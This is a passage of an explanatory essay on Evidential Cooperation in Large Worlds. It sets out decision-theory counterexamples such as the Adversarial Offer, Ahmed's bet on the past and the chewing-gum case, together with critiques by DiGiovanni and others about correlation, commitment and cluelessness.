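Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a certain loss by adding an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box if he gets the chance, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other event he might predict. He expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and kept his money.

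The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance, so her offer can still work even if, as a causalist might object, nobody could predict him so well. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The causalist still expects to gain at least 12.5 cents by buying one of them, but he loses 10 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A computer program that follows CDT would be even easier to exploit, since anyone with its source code could predict it perfectly.

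Tossing a coin to choose a box would help the buyer if the seller couldn't predict how it would land. But CDT never prefers a coin toss to the box that looks best, and the seller could also announce that she will empty both boxes if she sees him toss one.

Causalists can also modify their theory. On Tuesday, they could follow the plan they would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the $0.20 payment but doesn't help when there is only the single offer. They could instead consider several probability estimates at once and judge each option by the least favourable of them. A buyer who did this would refuse to buy either box, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they accept that it might not refute a modification of this second kind.

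Defecting dominates in ECL, but no option dominates in the Adversarial Offer, where buying a box is better than walking away if it contains money and worse if it doesn't. A causalist who fixed her theory in this way could therefore stop losing money to the seller and still refuse to help distant aliens.

### Betting on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues directly against dominance with a case that Kollin also uses. In it, you must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past causes you to take Bet 2 now.

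| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Take Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, and you can't change the past, so Ahmed argues that any genuine version of CDT must recommend Bet 1. Yet if you take Bet 1, you can be confident that P is false and that you will lose $1, whereas if you take Bet 2, you can be confident that P is true and that you will win $1. Kollin considers taking Bet 1 clearly irrational.

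A causalist can't justify taking Bet 2 by saying that it makes P true, because P is about the past state of the world, which your choice does not cause. Joyce has questioned whether this is a genuine decision problem. Brian Hedden accepts Ahmed's point against CDT but defends a similar theory based on what would have been the case had you chosen differently. That theory does not recommend Bet 1.

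In both the bet and ECL, dominance favors one option and evidence favors the other, but the evidence is much stronger in the bet. There, your choice all but settles whether P is true, while in ECL it raises the chance that a distant stranger cooperates by perhaps a tenth of a percentage point. If Ahmed is right, dominance is not a reliable guide when outcomes depend on your choice in this way. A causalist then needs some other reason to rely on dominance in ECL. The weakness of the evidence isn't enough, because a large population makes up for it.

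Kollin's last case is more doubtful. In Andy Egan's psychopath button, Paul can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he also thinks only a psychopath would press it, and he very much wants to live. CDT arguably recommends pressing, since pressing can't turn him into a psychopath, though Kollin acknowledges that causalists dispute this. The story is also underspecified. If Paul is entirely selfish, he may already have good reason to think he is a psychopath, in which case pressing gives him no new evidence and CDT recommends against it. If he cares about others, he might reasonably accept the risk of dying. The Adversarial Offer is harder to dismiss as underspecified because it states every payoff and probability the argument needs.

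### Smoking and chewing gum

Causalists have their own counterexamples to EDT, the best known of which is the smoking lesion. Susan would like to smoke. She believes that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a certain condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Most people agree that she should smoke. EDT seems to imply that she should not, because smoking would be evidence that she has the condition.

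Oesterheld discusses a version by Yudkowsky in which chewing gum protects against fatal throat abscesses, but a gene makes people both chew gum and get abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die of an abscess, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing therefore helps whether or not someone has the gene, even though chewers as a group die far more often. If treating acts as evidence meant giving up gum in this case, that way of making decisions would be a poor basis for cooperating with aliens.

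The usual answer is the tickle defence. The gene presumably works by giving people a desire (a "tickle") to chew. Once you notice whether you have that desire, your choice to chew or not gives you no further evidence about your genes. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no evidence of rain if you know that the sprinkler has been on. The defence works if people can tell what they want and if the gene affects their choices only through that desire. It doesn't cover XOR Blackmail, another objection to EDT that the FAQ mentions, in which a predictor words a demand for money so that paying is good news about something the payment can't affect. Ahmed defends EDT there on other grounds.

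Oesterheld's second answer does not depend on EDT. In the gum case, a gene influences both your choice and your health, whereas in superrational cooperation the choices match because the agents reason in similar ways. Some decision theories, such as Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, treat these correlations differently and recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a copy. Medical cases are therefore a problem for some versions of EDT, but they do not show that ECL is mistaken.

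### The evidentialist's wager

Someone who finds all this inconclusive might still have a reason to act on ECL. In what William MacAskill and colleagues call the evidentialist's wager, you weigh each decision theory by how likely you think it is to be right and how much is at stake if it is. Much more is at stake under EDT, because your choice then counts as evidence about a great many other agents. So even a small degree of belief in EDT can decide what you should do. Oesterheld makes a similar suggestion to causalists in a footnote, and says he isn't certain of any decision theory himself.

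In the million-agent example, defecting is better by $0.97 if CDT is right, and cooperating is better by about $9.33 if EDT is right. If a dollar counts the same under both theories, you should cooperate once you give EDT a probability above roughly 9 per cent. With a thousand times as many agents, the gain from cooperating under EDT grows to about $10,300 while the gain from defecting under CDT is still $0.97, so a one in ten thousand probability of EDT is enough.

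At that point the wager starts to look like Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over the wallet. Most people think something must be wrong with this reasoning, even if they can't say what.

Oesterheld answers that ECL usually makes a good result likely. He imagines a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. The box almost certainly holds many blue balls. Similarly, a small chance of influencing each of a vast number of agents makes it nearly certain that you influence many of them, provided the chances are mostly independent. Nguyen and Aldred add that if you have a small but definite influence on every agent, the influences add up and there is no gamble.

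Neither answer helps someone who is almost sure that CDT is right. Her doubt is about whether this kind of influence should count at all, so it applies to every agent at once. She thinks she almost certainly has no reason to cooperate with any of them, but there is a tiny chance that she has a reason to cooperate with all of them. Having more agents increases the possible gain from cooperating, but not the chance that she has a reason to do it.

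Nguyen and Aldred accept that the charge of Pascal's mugging holds in her case. They say they too are uncomfortable betting on philosophical views they consider absurd. They reply that nobody should be that confident in CDT, so they need Kollin's arguments to create substantial doubt about it. The headline survey figures don't show how many two-boxers are that confident, because the figures combine those who accept two-boxing with those who only lean towards it.

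## Doubts that do not depend on causal decision theory

Nguyen and Aldred knew of no public critiques of ECL when they published their explainer in February 2024, but in their FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, they mention unpublished work arguing that agents have such different options that ECL is irrelevant. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk whom they thank for comments on a draft, has since published his own doubts in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025). The Center dates the essay 26 December 2025, though DiGiovanni said when he posted a link to it that he had written it "a while back".

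DiGiovanni doubts that ECL gives humans or early AIs a reason to do anything they would not have done anyway, even if they accept a decision theory that favours cooperating with a copy. He thinks this doubt probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. On the model of decision-making he sketches, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

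In Nguyen and Aldred's terms, this means the influence ratio is low. If it were one fiftieth, for example, then under Finnveden's formula helping a random civilisation would be only 9 per cent more valuable, instead of about two and a half times as valuable.

### Near-copies and strangers

Oesterheld points out that a decision theory leaves open which goals to pursue, so an agent can reason as you do and want something else. But your choice may still be weaker evidence about what she will do than about what agents who also share your values will do, and the ratio depends on how the two compare.

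Even a few near-copies can cancel the advantage of cooperating. Take the example with a million agents again, but suppose that your choice raises every other agent's probability of choosing likewise by 0.001, whatever she values. The ratio is then 1, and cooperating is much better than defecting. Now suppose that some of the 10,000 agents with your values are near-copies who are certain to do what you do. About 20 of them are enough to cancel the advantage. Together they count for twice as much as all the other agents who share your values, and each produces $1 for your values by defecting but only 3 cents by cooperating.

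In a larger population, the break-even share would still be about one in 500 of the agents who share your values. If your values are very specific, near-copies might make up most of that group. If you just want less suffering, they might be a tiny part of it, because agents unlike you could want the same thing. In the FAQ, Nguyen and Aldred set exact copies aside, saying that your influence on them doesn't affect what you should do because they share your values. But in their example it does, because what those copies give up counts against cooperating.

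There is also reason to expect that the agents most correlated with us will want what we want. For two agents' choices to match, both must accept a decision theory that favours cooperation, form beliefs in similar ways and have similar evidence. If their beliefs or evidence differ too much, one may conclude that they are correlated while the other does not. Unrelated agents could develop these similarities independently, but a common origin is a more likely explanation, just as two animals that look and behave alike are usually related. The genes, upbringing or training that make two agents think alike probably also affect what they want.

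Critics add that these correlations are fragile. The same person might work through the argument for ECL and cooperate on a good day, but dismiss it and defect when tired. This fragility is an objection only if it weakens your influence on agents with different values more than your influence on agents who share your values. If it weakens both by the same factor, their ratio stays the same. The argument from common origins gives a plausible reason to expect a difference, but no estimate of its size.

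That argument also undermines one of Nguyen and Aldred's hopes. They suggest in the FAQ that even if we can cooperate only with a narrow set of agents, those agents' values may be roughly typical of a much larger group, such as all evolved civilisations. We could then make rough guesses about the larger group and help it. But if most correlations come from a common origin, the agents we influence are an unusual sample, and much of our help would go to agents whose choices aren't correlated with ours.

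In their draft, Nguyen and colleagues give the main argument for correlation with strangers. If there is one correct way to reason, good reasoners should converge on it. If there isn't, successful agents should still converge to some extent on ways of reasoning that work. Some of these agents would cooperate with near-copies, generalise from there, and arrive at something like ECL. Nguyen and colleagues note that this is contested.

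DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the idea that there is a correct way to reason, but he takes seriously the possibility that even superintelligent agents would not converge on it. He points out that well-informed people still disagree about what it means to "win" in standard decision theory puzzles. Writing about bargaining between AI systems, he has also argued that selection favours agents whom others treat well after observing them. Distant agents never observe one another, so this kind of selection gives them no reason to practise ECL. In the discussion below the FAQ, Nguyen suspects that evolution should favour CDT in the long run, though not all humans have become causal decision theorists.

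The problem is worse for anyone who bases ECL on functional decision theory. In principle, any two agents who follow that theory will make the same choice in the same situation. But as DiGiovanni notes, drawing on an argument of Kollin's, real agents can't carry out the calculations it requires. They have to use shortcuts to estimate how good their options are, and sort what they perceive into their own concepts. Two agents are very unlikely to use exactly the same shortcuts and concepts unless they are exact copies, and exact copies have the same values and so nothing to trade. The objection is weaker against evidential decision theory, because that theory allows for partial correlation.

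Nguyen thinks the influence ratio is high enough for cooperation to be worthwhile, but DiGiovanni's model suggests that it is probably too low. Neither view is based on a measurement. Nguyen and Aldred argue for acting now on the grounds that trying to make our AI cooperative is evidence that other civilisations are trying as well. People have to make that decision before any superintelligence exists, so this argument is also weaker if DiGiovanni is right about humans.

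### One commitment for everyone

Distant civilisations will have very different options from ours, and they may not agree with us about what counts as doing nothing. In a case from the FAQ, another agent can pay $1 so that you get $10, give you $1 at no cost to herself, or give you nothing. You might think the second option is her default, while she might think it is the third. You would then disagree about which of your actions corresponds to each of hers.

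Nguyen and Aldred think such problems make ECL less valuable but not irrelevant. They hope that many different agents will find it natural to make the same abstract commitment, which is to do their best from then on for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. They also assume that agents can make this commitment and are in fairly similar situations when deciding whether to make it. If so, it doesn't matter how different the agents' later actions are.

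A commenter below the FAQ calls this "a huge crux" and is unconvinced. Suppose that in January Alice sincerely intends to help a broad range of values, and in June she gets the chance to do something much better for those values than for her own. The commenter tentatively thinks that doing it would not be evidence that she was really committed in January, and so would not be evidence that distant agents in the same position were committed too. In June, Alice knows how she is making her decision, and she knows that she is not simply maximising the values she meant to serve. Given that knowledge, her choice is no further evidence about January. It is evidence only about agents who face a decision like her June decision, and there may be few of them.

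This argument is much like the tickle defence in the chewing gum case, except that it counts against ECL. Alice's knowledge of her own reasons takes the place of the known desire to chew. Evidentialists who use the tickle defence to rescue EDT can't easily dismiss this argument.

Alice could try to change herself instead, for example by spending time among people with other values until she cares about those values more. The commenter would be wary of making irreversible changes based on such a complicated argument. People can't commit to changing back if the argument turns out to be confused, as an ideal agent could. The more specific Alice's method is, the fewer distant agents face the same choice of whether to use it.

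Updatelessness might solve the problem, because an updateless Alice would do in June whatever she would have committed to in January. Nguyen is unsure whether people need to commit now or whether updatelessness would let a civilisation make up later for not having committed. DiGiovanni rejects updatelessness as a general rule. He sees no independent reason to stick to an earlier plan once you have learned more and your incentives have changed. He also asks why anyone would expect their future self to honour a commitment it no longer wants to keep.

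An AI could perhaps commit more reliably than a person if its developers built the commitment in, but the developers would first have to keep their own commitment to build it that way. DiGiovanni makes this point about two developers racing to build a superintelligence on Earth, who would each like the winner's AI to adopt a compromise utility function. Before the race ends, they can tell themselves that they intend to build such an AI, but he calls this "cheap talk" because the winner will no longer have an incentive to do it.

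### Estimates that nobody can check

There may also be no fact about how strong these correlations are. Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each can read the other's code, but neither can work out in time what the other will do. Alice notices that the two programs are similar and concludes that if she cooperates, Bob probably will too. But her code already determines what she will do. If she ends up defecting, nothing will ever show whether she was right about what Bob would have done if she had cooperated.

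Capable reasoners should come to agree about what programs actually do, because they can check. They get much less feedback on their rules of thumb for what a program would have done, so they might settle on different ones. Alice might decide against making a cooperative commitment because she expects Bob to react badly, even though Bob thinks he would have cooperated too. Both then lose the gains from cooperating, and nothing that happens shows either of them to be wrong.

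Programs that meet repeatedly could sometimes cooperate at random to see what happens. Distant civilisations can't learn this way, because they never observe one another's choices. Powerful agents might still end up with the same rules of thumb if one set works best for reasoning in general, but that is an additional assumption.

None of this shows that the influence ratio is low. An evidential decision theorist acts on her own probabilities, so if she thinks the ratio is high enough, she should cooperate. But agents with other values are then less likely to share her estimate, and some will defect because theirs is lower. The disagreement between Nguyen and DiGiovanni would also be hard to settle, since neither could point to an observation that would prove the other wrong.

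### Distance, cluelessness and infinity

ECL has little to offer people who don't care much about events in parts of the universe they can never affect, because distant agents can benefit them only by changing what happens far away. This limits who has a reason to take part, but it isn't a flaw in the argument. Oesterheld already requires partners to care about the regions where other cooperators live. We are similarly limited in what we can do for others. In the FAQ's examples, we can't help a distant agent who wants to have ice cream herself, but we could help one who wants there to be green triangles in our part of the universe.

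Readers also ask how agents can benefit from cooperating if nothing connects their regions. In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, somebody hands out money, but in ECL the payoff is the state of the world itself. An agent who wants paperclips to exist benefits from an extra paperclip wherever it is.

Cluelessness is a harder problem. In a large universe, our choices might be correlated with strange events we know nothing about, and those could outweigh all the benefits we can foresee. Nguyen and Aldred say in the FAQ that they are not experts on this but don't think it is a special problem for ECL. If acausal influence is real, someone who ignores ECL and works on farm animal welfare has these unpredictable effects too.

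A second version of the objection, aimed at ECL in particular, is that if you have acausal effects, you have no idea what to do, so you might as well act as though you had none. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with this, because always assuming that you are not clueless would lead to many other uncomfortable wagers. The assumption also doesn't remove the uncertainty. Suppose you think it 90 per cent likely that you have no acausal influence. If you have none, some act does 10 units of good. If you have some, the act could do anything from 1,000 units of harm to 2,000 units of good. Its expected value is between −91 and 209, so you still can't tell whether it is a good idea.

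If the universe is infinite, we may be unable to say that cooperating is better than defecting. Suppose infinitely many copies of you each gain $1 by defecting or $10 by cooperating. In the standard arithmetic of infinite numbers, the total gain to your values is the same infinite amount either way. Nguyen and Aldred reply that infinity causes trouble for ethics in general, and that several leading proposals for handling it rank the $10 above the $1. One compares the totals within larger and larger regions. Another gives an agent less weight if picking it out takes a longer computer program. Nguyen and Aldred admit that no proposal is fully satisfactory, and that a few, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "causal approach", cause particular problems for ECL.

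### ECL and acausal trade

Acausal trade usually means an exchange between agents who can't communicate, in which each does something for the other on condition that the other reciprocates. In discussions of it, the agents often simulate each other to find out whether the condition is met. Nguyen and Aldred say that ECL is typically different, because it relies directly on the correlation between the agents' choices. If they are right, ECL doesn't require agents to model each other's minds in detail.

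A commenter below the FAQ questions this distinction, citing Oesterheld's view that superrationality can count as a kind of acausal trade in which both sides already know they are correlated and so don't need to model each other. The commenter suspects that the modelling is still necessary. Suppose you and another agent are very similar, except that you are reasoning about ECL and she isn't. That difference might destroy the correlation, so you need to check that the correlation survives your taking it into account. Doing so might look a lot like ordinary acausal trade.

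In reply, Nguyen admitted to being "really confused" about the exact relationship and offered tentative differences. ECL uses the correlation between your choice and another agent's choice, while prediction-based trade uses the correlation between your choice and her prediction of it. In principle, you could even practise ECL with a rock, which can't predict what you will do, if you had reason to think it was more likely to fall when you acted a certain way. In acausal trade, you usually want to verify that your partner is cooperating and to learn a lot about her. In ECL, you don't need to verify this, and learning more about the other agent may make things worse, as it did when the postal worker revealed the other players' replies.

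Nguyen's distinctions do not fully answer the objection. If thinking about ECL destroys your correlation with agents who haven't thought about it, your possible partners are agents who reached ECL by reasoning much like yours. This group is narrower than the group of all agents who would cooperate with a copy, and near-copies of you may make up a larger share of it.

### The debate since the explainer

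DiGiovanni thinks his critique of ECL "basically holds up" but is less important than other things people could be thinking about. He has turned to what he sees as deeper mistakes, including the assumption that a rational person should have a precise probability for everything.

His criticism of precise probabilities also applies to ECL, because the influence ratio compares two probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate well. Someone might reasonably say only that the ratio is between 0.05 and 0.8. In the example with a million agents, cooperating is worthwhile only if the ratio is above about 0.33, so they could not say whether they should cooperate.
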